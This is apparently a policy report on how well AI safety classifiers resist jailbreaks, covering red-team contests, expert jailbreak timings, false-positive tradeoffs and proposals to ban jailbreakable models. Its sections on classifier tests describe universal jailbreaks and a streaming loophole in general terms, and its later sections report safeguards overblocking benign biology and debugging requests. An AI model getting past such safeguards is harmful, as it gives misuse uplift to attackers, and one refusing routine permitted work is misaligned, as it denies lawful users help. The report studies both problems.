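These theorems show only that some unfilterable models exist, which is the larger gap between them and real products. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof is contrived, and nobody has shown that Fable 5 or any other commercial model resembles it. But Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

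Their theorems also concern filters that cannot see inside the model. They conclude that outside filters alone will not make a model safe, which is an argument for safeguards that use the model's internal workings. The probe in Fable 5 is one such safeguard because it reads the model's activations. None of these theorems shows that such a probe must fail or that it can succeed.

The three papers give good reason to distrust any promise of perfect security, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how much time or money an attacker would need to jailbreak a particular model.

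### Errors in a learned boundary

A simpler argument doesn't depend on cryptography. Developers train a classifier on examples instead of writing a complete rule for separating harmful requests from harmless ones, so the classifier learns only an approximate boundary between them. As CNAS points out, better data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalizes perfectly to requests unlike those in its training. Some requests will therefore be misclassified.

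A classifier's average error rate is a poor measure of how it performs against someone searching for its errors. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 100,000. An ordinary user will probably never encounter a miss, but an attacker can keep changing a request until one version gets through, then use what worked to find others.

A wider safety margin, such as the one Anthropic built into Fable 5, makes these errors less serious because many of the remaining misses let through something of little value to an attacker, but it does not eliminate them. In the extreme case, a classifier that blocks every request misses nothing, and Ball and colleagues had to exclude this trivial solution from their theorems.

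Better training can't solve the dual-use problem either. The same request can be harmful from one person and harmless from another, so any rule based only on the text will be wrong for one of them.

This argument describes what to expect of any learned classifier. It doesn't prove the point for each one, but experience supports it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) noted that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that the company still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use.

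### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed studies of how well classifiers resist determined people. Both concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the first, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on a model's inputs and another on its outputs. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

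According to Anthropic, 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent at least 3,000 hours on the task, and more likely about 4,700. To win the full prize, a participant had to get ten forbidden questions answered with a single technique. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in similar detail to the unguarded model's.

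One entry seemed to succeed at first because the software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Of these, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

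In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system built to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 exchanges on it. The system held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

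Anthropic noted two ways in which the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Even so, the result shows that the first study's thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak did not mean a similar system would withstand a few thousand more.

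The second study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes the successor system. The researchers found that the original design was vulnerable partly because it judged questions and answers separately. They tried three replacements and paid people to attack each one. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

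| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Added computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
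| Probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the system that Anthropic considered ready for commercial use. People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, while the four broadest jailbreaks of the original design had taken an average of 27. To measure refusals, the researchers ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

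The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in security over the earlier designs is harder to judge because the last system's rate is based on a single high-risk jailbreak. If that system had been as vulnerable as the one above it in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two high-risk jailbreaks, and even at the original design's rate they would have produced only about four. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

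According to a footnote in the paper, the third system's zero covers only the paid contest. Expert attackers working outside it found universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Test results depend heavily on who is attacking and what tools they have.

These results also don't transfer directly to the dispute over Fable 5, which was about cybersecurity. A classifier for cybersecurity has to make much finer distinctions, because programmers look for flaws in code every day, whereas few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with chemical weapons.

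### How long experts need

AISI has tested safeguards from several companies, and it publishes how long its experts took to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

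The time needed to jailbreak a leading system increased sharply in at least one area. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

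The improvement was very uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and models sometimes answered forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Systems that resisted well on biology often did much worse on other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

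More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack contest, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into building and testing defenses. That is encouraging for regulation, because rules can influence that work. It also suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make models resistant.

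Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS sees this as the start of a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find again. Two months later, AISI tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI said it had released with its strongest safeguards to date. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours.

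Six hours is slightly less than the seven that AISI reported for the stronger system in 2025, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had weaker safeguards. The two tests may have covered different subjects, and the testers had better tools by 2026. Expert time depends on the attack methods as well as the safeguards, so it can fall even if the safeguards don't change, and a figure may be too optimistic a few months after the test.

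### Fable 5 and the meaning of "universal"

AISI also attacked Fable 5 before its release. CNAS, citing Anthropic's System Card, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Yet Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that none of the testers, including AISI, had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Both accounts can be true. Anthropic used "universal" to mean a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unblocks a wide range of cybersecurity abilities. CNAS uses the word for AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 but not for the one against Fable 5. It also distinguishes a jailbreak's breadth from its depth, which is whether it works only in a single exchange or also throughout a long task. AISI's progress over those days was in depth. The most likely explanation is that its Fable 5 jailbreak worked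 on long tasks but covered too few kinds of task to meet Anthropic's definition.

It is unclear how many kinds of question a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, because developers define the term differently. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority, but when they report that nobody found one for their final system, they mean that nobody got all eight questions answered. The one high-risk jailbreak they report got at least six of the eight answered, so it was arguably universal by their own definition. They could therefore have reported either "no universal jailbreaks" or "one universal jailbreak" from the same test.

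In June, Anthropic's summary of the System Card described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)." In its statement after the shutdown, Anthropic predicted that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect the successful ones quickly.

Other releases in 2026 followed a similar approach. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures OpenAI's effort and does not by itself show how hard GPT-5.6 is to jailbreak. The company planned to keep searching after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people reported. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards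 as Fable 5, and it now invites outside researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Both companies evidently expect more jailbreaks to be found.

### What stronger safeguards deliver

The clearest benefit is that attackers need more time and skill. Someone who could once copy a known trick may now have to invent a new one. This probably stops many casual users and delays some serious ones. But seven hours is only one working day for an expert, which an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can easily pay for. Most of the extra work also falls on the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person shares it, others may need very little skill to use it until the provider blocks it.

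Fast detection matters about as much as initial resistance. A hosted model that takes seven hours to jailbreak and a day to fix may be safer in practice than one that takes 20 hours to jailbreak and stays vulnerable for months. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could study and respond to jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this policy hurt its business with some customers.

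Safeguards can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. To get past them, attackers often have to make the model work in awkward ways, which can make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, it normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An amateur following instructions of that quality might well fail without knowing why. This protection is unreliable, however, because AISI's universal jailbreaks caused little loss of accuracy, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of a model's ability.

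AISI thinks strong safeguards on the leading models benefit society mainly by delaying the point at which dangerous uses become cheap and widely available. Developing a model with any given ability becomes cheaper every year, so less careful developers will eventually offer what only a few guarded models can do today. In the meantime, defenders can use the same abilities to protect themselves, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

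## What tighter safeguards cost lawful users

Safeguards that stop more attacks usually block more harmless requests too. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a small share of harmless requests on average, but a very large share in a few fields. At launch, the model's classifiers blocked even high-school biology questions. A rule against all jailbreaks would push developers toward much stricter safeguards.

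### How a cut-off works

A classifier scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a cut-off chosen by the provider. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, partly because an intruder and a professional security tester may ask for exactly the same thing, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely. A lower cut-off therefore blocks more attacks but also more lawful work.

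Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and the provider is choosing between two cut-offs.

| | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Attacks missed | One a day | One every ten days |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked each day | About 50,000 | About 500,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each attack caught | About 500 | About 5,000 |

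Even the looser setting blocks far more harmless requests than attacks. Only one request in 100,000 is malicious, so a small error rate on the rest produces many mistakes.

Over ten days, the stricter setting stops nine more attacks and blocks about 4.5 million more harmless requests, or half a million for each extra attack stopped. Blocking that many might be reasonable if it stops someone from making a pandemic virus, but it would be absurd if it stops someone from defacing a website.

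Lowering the cut-off further doesn't by itself guarantee zero misses. The provider could find a cut-off that catches all 100 current attacks, but attackers can later reword their requests until one scores below it. Because the score is imperfect, the provider can't be sure that every request it lets through is harmless. It could be certain only by lowering the cut-off until it blocks everything, or by answering only questions that someone had approved in advance.

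Providers can also improve the classifier so that it catches the same attacks with fewer false positives, as Anthropic did for weapons questions. This helps less in dual-use fields such as cybersecurity.

### What Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains the model's classifiers to tell apart.

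| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
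| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow it |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk category and includes some benign requests. In terms of the example above, Anthropic chose a low cut-off and accepted the extra false positives. Even the prohibited category includes some lawful work. Security teams regularly practice evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks this because it is common in real attacks and can do so much harm.

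The categories can be hard to apply because a single piece of work can fall into several of them. Amazon's test of Fable 5 involved fixing known flaws (benign), finding flaws that other models can also find (low-risk), and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit (high-risk). Officials and Anthropic could therefore classify the same result differently.

A blocked request is less of a problem for the user when Opus 4.8 answers instead, as it did in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

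### Biology questions

That average hid large differences between fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects June results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Testers reported a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. Vals AI reported a rate of nearly 100% for biology and cybersecurity questions.

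Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked ones, but only 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

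They also let through all 15 questions on computer security, which seems to contradict Vals AI's result. The results probably differ because the small test covered textbook knowledge, which Anthropic counts as benign, while Vals AI's questions were closer to practical security work. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern in biology is unlikely to be due to chance.

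Anthropic had expected this, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On August 7, it announced a replacement. It had rewritten the rules that define allowed and forbidden content, with advice from inside and outside experts, and used them to produce new training data. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

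People can now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results or study for a biology exam. Anthropic still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, so the public version remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

About two months of work removed most of the false positives, which suggests that much of the original burden on lawful users came from releasing the model early. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a miss rate in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also made attacks easier.

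### Coding after the July fix

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in response to Amazon's report at first flagged routine coding and debugging more often, as the company had warned it would.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores on a software engineering test before and after its return. The share of tasks that Fable 5 solved on the first attempt fell from about 65% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead over the older model.

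Nearly all the loss came from debugging with the logs and other records that running software produces. Fable 5's score on those tasks dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%, while its score on connecting systems fell by only two points. Its results on office tasks, such as those in professional services, hardly changed. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the drop came in the kind of work that Anthropic had warned about. Anthropic also lists debugging and log analysis as benign uses, so by its own standard most of these blocks were probably mistakes.

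*Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from The Batch, reports that some users complained within days that the model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably concern the broad launch classifier, which Anthropic had not yet replaced. The company promised to get better over the following weeks at separating legitimate coding requests from misuse.

The benefit of the July fix looks small by comparison, because weaker models could already reproduce the results Amazon's researchers were known to have obtained.

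### The defenders' argument

Security professionals had complained about Fable 5's safeguards from the start. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes workers reporting online that they could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks. After the export controls took Fable 5 offline, many of them argued more broadly that restricting this kind of work hurts defenders more than attackers.

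Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the June 14 open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including 21 chief executives and at least 26 current or former heads of security.

The signatories argued that defenders need to check decades of old code and find the flaws before their adversaries do. Attackers who cannot use Fable 5 can turn to other models that find similar flaws, including Chinese ones that anyone can download. A restriction on one American model therefore mainly affects people who follow the rules. The signatories accepted some regulation but wanted restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and no broader than public safety requires.

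Katie Moussouris argued in her post for Luta Security that removing the ability behind Amazon's technique would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs.

Moussouris had also seen a security rule written too broadly before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that also covered much defensive work, such as reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was part of the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

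In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos accepts that a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, can serve as a blueprint for breaking into a system, but he adds that it also helps a security team work out how to protect that system. He says only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug.

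The main reply is that attackers benefit from the same work, as Kahn said of Amazon's technique. Anthropic adds that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or by studying its patch, so the company blocks automatic exploit writing.

Anthropic mostly agrees with the defenders about finding flaws. It cites a long-standing view among security experts, which the US government shares, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. That view assumes disclosure, but a criminal who uses Fable 5 to find a flaw will keep it secret. The argument therefore applies to AI models only if defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, which is plausible but hard to measure.

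The open letter also contains a tension. If Fable 5 is not uniquely good at finding flaws, defenders lose little without it, but if it is the best tool available, attackers will want it too. Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security startup Embroidery, criticized the letter as contradictory. He also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos's full abilities anyway, because Anthropic reserved them for selected partners. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer opposed the government's order but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat.

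Separate access for vetted defenders, which Anthropic offers through Mythos 5, would reduce the conflict between strict safeguards and lawful security work. The public model could stay strict while vetted defenders kept the strongest tools for protecting software, but other defenders would not benefit.

Anthropic has since moved closer to the defenders' position on the public model as well. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around the start of September 2026, will look for flaws in source code for any user who asks. Less than three months earlier, in June, Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get Fable 5 to find flaws. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on programming tasks, noted of Fable 5.1 that "it does security work now." Anthropic still sends exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs to Opus models.

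Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from allowing work that Anthropic used to block, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers have become. Anthropic says in Fable 5.1's system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. The classifiers still trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5. If other developers follow the same approach, each stronger model may bring back some of the false positives that better classifiers had removed.

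### Thirty days of stored conversations

Monitoring can also burden customers whose requests never trigger a classifier. The 30-day retention rule Anthropic announced at launch covered all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The company uses the records to find false positives as well as jailbreaks. It promised not to train new models on them and to log every time a person views them.

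Anthropic's data retention requirement affected organizations that had arranged for the company to keep none of their data. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing confidential data would have conflicted with their privacy obligations.

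The rule also deterred at least one independent tester. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's private questions. Regulators should care because a safeguard that discourages outside testing makes a model harder to check.

Anthropic plans a system that would keep the records on customers' own infrastructure, with the customer's staff doing any human review by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November 2026 the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5 and its successors, but eligible businesses could temporarily use them with no retention. Classifiers still check those businesses' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search later for an attack spread over several weeks. It can withdraw the arrangement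 if it finds misuse.

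## Would a ban on jailbreakable models leave a country without usable AI?

Blocked questions and stored conversations are a burden on people who still have a model to use. An absolute standard might leave them without one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone can jailbreak every capable general-purpose model.
2. The rule forbids companies to offer a model that someone can jailbreak.
3. So no company may offer a capable general-purpose model.

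The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise generalizes from experience, mainly that of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which by the end of 2025 had broken every system it had tested. A future model could be an exception, but that wouldn't help its developer if the rule required proof before release, because nobody can currently prove that a useful model is unbreakable.

Officials could instead ban a model only after someone reports a jailbreak. A company could then keep offering a model that had been jailbroken, as long as nobody reported it. Fable 5 lasted three days under a similar rule. Developers would also have a reason to keep outside testers away, since any successful test could get the model banned.

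### From a halt in new releases to no AI at all

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers if the standard were applied across the industry. The claim covers only new models, and it follows from its premises if officials treat every company alike. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, but had also said at launch that people would find jailbreaks. The prediction is untested because the government never applied the standard to the whole industry and let Fable 5 return without a guarantee against future jailbreaks.

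There seems to be little reason to limit such a rule to new models, since people can jailbreak old ones too, often more easily. Mowshowitz made this point by noting that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Either the order was arbitrary, he wrote, or it raised the question of "who is next?" Lawmakers could exempt models already on the market, as they often do with other products, and the June order did leave Anthropic's older models available. But the public would then keep models with weaker safeguards and lose newer ones with stronger safeguards. This could still make sense if the older models were too weak to do much damage, but the exemption would then be based on their capabilities rather than their resistance to jailbreaks.

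A country that banned jailbreakable models would lose its chatbots and coding agents, which are what most people now mean by AI, but it would keep some useful narrower systems. Banks could still use software that detects fraud, and hospitals could still use software that reads scans, because neither will explain how to make a pathogen, whatever the user types. Mowshowitz comes close to the more extreme conclusion that nothing useful would remain when he writes that a developer can make a model fully safe only by making it fully useless. This is roughly right today for a general chatbot, since the only classifier certain to miss nothing is one that blocks everything. It would apply to a whole country only if general-purpose models were the only useful kind of AI.

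Whether even that much follows depends on what developers and lawmakers could do to avoid it.

### Removing the dangerous ability

If a developer removed a model's dangerous abilities, an attacker who got past its refusals would gain nothing useful. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026.

Maier (2026) describes the method in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. For comparison, it also trained a version with both left in.

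Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defenses switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

That is a small reduction. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new round of training had therefore added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten. The failure rate did double, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to an attacker who needs to break into one particular system but would hardly affect one who can choose among many targets.

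The cuts don't seem to have hurt the model's ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the released version 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Keeping that skill is good for lawful users, but it probably also explains why so much hacking ability survived, since a model that understands how programs work can often see how they fail. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* in June that nobody can separate the two skills finely enough, so the only sure way to stop Fable 5 from revealing flaws was to take away much of its ability to code. Moonshot's figures support him on removing the ability itself, but he was too pessimistic about blocking the particular technique that Amazon reported, which Anthropic's new classifier now blocks almost every time.

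Filtering may work better in biology, where a dangerous project often depends on specific knowledge that a developer can leave out. AISI's results on protein models suggest this, though fine-tuning may restore the knowledge that was filtered out.

Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability beyond what people could already get, rather than to make the model harmless. The company says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need such tools to check old code that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wanted the best open model for this work would have little reason to choose Moonshot's. K3.1 Pro could plausibly pass a rule about uplift but would fail one that forbade any model with dangerous abilities that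 a user can unlock.

### Admitting only vetted users

A developer can keep an ability in a model and restrict who gets access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI did with the first release of GPT-5.6. A jailbreak of cybersecurity safeguards gives little to users who have permission to write exploits, because the model will already write them on request.

This approach had political support before the shutdown. In a May 2026 letter to the National Cyber Director (published by Rep. Latta's office, 2026), members of Congress asked for a plan that would, among other things, give more trusted defenders controlled access to AI systems that find software flaws. Gordon (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that institutions in about 15 countries had already received Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important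 software.

Vetting would keep a country's banks, power companies and security agencies supplied with AI, but it wouldn't do much for everyone else. The government's approved list in late June had more than 100 organizations on it, while Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of users. Officials also came to distrust the vetting after learning that one organization with access to Mythos had suspected links to China. A dishonest employee at a vetted organization wouldn't need a jailbreak to misuse the model.

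Developers could try to extend vetting to the general public. Around the time of the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow checks of users' age and identity, and Mowshowitz guessed that the company was preparing for the export controls. Developers could use such checks to enforce a rule about nationality. The checks are much less useful for preventing misuse, because a passport doesn't show what its holder wants to do with the model. People may still behave better when the provider knows their names.

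### Offering weaker models

Anthropic already passes risky requests blocked on Fable 5 to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's *Fable Is Back* suggests that if each stronger model has to hand sensitive work to an older one, the abilities people can use may stay at the level of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. That seems too pessimistic for most work, since Fable 5 kept about half of its lead in coding and nearly all of its lead in office tasks after the July fix. It is more accurate for exploit writing, where the safeguard is meant to keep users at the older model's level.

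An absolute standard would rule out this compromise, because people can jailbreak Opus 4.8 too. Developers would have to use a model too weak to do anything that a safeguard should block. The evidence from June suggests that this model would be much weaker than Opus 4.8, since even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration that had caused such alarm.

It is also hard to guarantee that a model is weak, because its abilities depend partly on the software around it. Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that this software, called a harness, matters as much as the model. A harness is ordinary code that connects a model to tools such as web search, and sometimes to other models. With a better harness, a model that looked harmless when its developer tested it can do more than it did in those tests.

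Specialized models are more promising. A company could offer one model that only translates and another that only drafts contracts, each trained on little else. An attacker who jailbroke such a model would gain far fewer capabilities, and a country could still do much useful work with them. But these models would lack the ability to combine skills, which made today's models popular and provides much of their value. A current model can, for example, read a research paper, write a program to check its results and explain the errors.

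### Defining a jailbreak by the harm it allows

Lawmakers could also change the second premise by counting a jailbreak only if it gives someone a serious new ability to do harm. They need some definition of this kind anyway, because a model without safeguards can't be jailbroken. Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws in Amazon's report without any bypass, so a rule that counted only bypasses would penalize Fable 5 for blocking requests that its competitors answered. A developer could even comply by removing its safeguards. To prevent that, the law has to specify which outputs a model must not produce, and for whom.

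Mowshowitz thinks every usable model has some vulnerabilities, so they should be judged by their severity. A definition based on harm would fit his view but not that of David Sacks, who had held Anthropic responsible for patching even small vulnerabilities. Amazon's technique would probably not count under that definition if Anthropic is right that the technique provided no uplift.

Limiting the rule to serious harm makes the first premise much less certain. Many capable models have jailbreaks that embarrass their makers, but fewer have jailbreaks that would help someone cause a disaster, partly because many models lack the ability. The premise doesn't become false, though. AISI's universal jailbreaks only slightly reduced the models' accuracy, so some leading models would still fail. Such a rule would leave most AI on the market and mainly affect the strongest models, as most people who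 want regulation would prefer. It would no longer be an absolute standard in the ordinary sense, because someone would have to decide how much harm is too much.

### Open-weight models and foreign suppliers

An absolute standard would affect open-weight models most. Anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing, so the rule would forbid every open model with dangerous abilities, no matter how careful its developer was.

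Some developers have not been very careful about safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the results. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, so the testers didn't need to remove them. K3 was still much worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while they averaged 28.5.

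A government can order a company to stop offering an open model, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that people around the world share new weights within minutes. Peng thinks a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. AISI has called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

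So a country that adopted a strict rule would probably still have AI, but some of it would be foreign and less well guarded. Alex Stamos, who led the security experts' open letter in June, told Axios that Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analyzing security flaws. He called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down America's best tools while China was collecting vulnerabilities.

Gordon gathered early evidence of a shift toward open models. On the Monday after the shutdown, shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas, better known as Z.ai, rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong. The company had just released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised that nobody could take it away from users. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected companies and governments to look at non-American models until the US government explained how it would judge new models. In the week of the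 shutdown, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, all came from Chinese companies.

Little of this evidence measures whether people switched because of the order. The share price reflects what investors expected, and the release of GLM-5.2 probably explains part of the rise. The shutdown happened on a Friday evening, so most of the usage behind the OpenRouter ranking came before it. Price is a simpler explanation for the ranking, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, against $50 for Fable 5. Triolo's prediction is more persuasive, because a foreign company that depends on an American model now has to consider that Washington may cut it off without notice.

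Users who switched to open models would give up some quality. AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A half-year delay is tolerable for most office work, but it could be serious in security if attackers elsewhere have the newer model.

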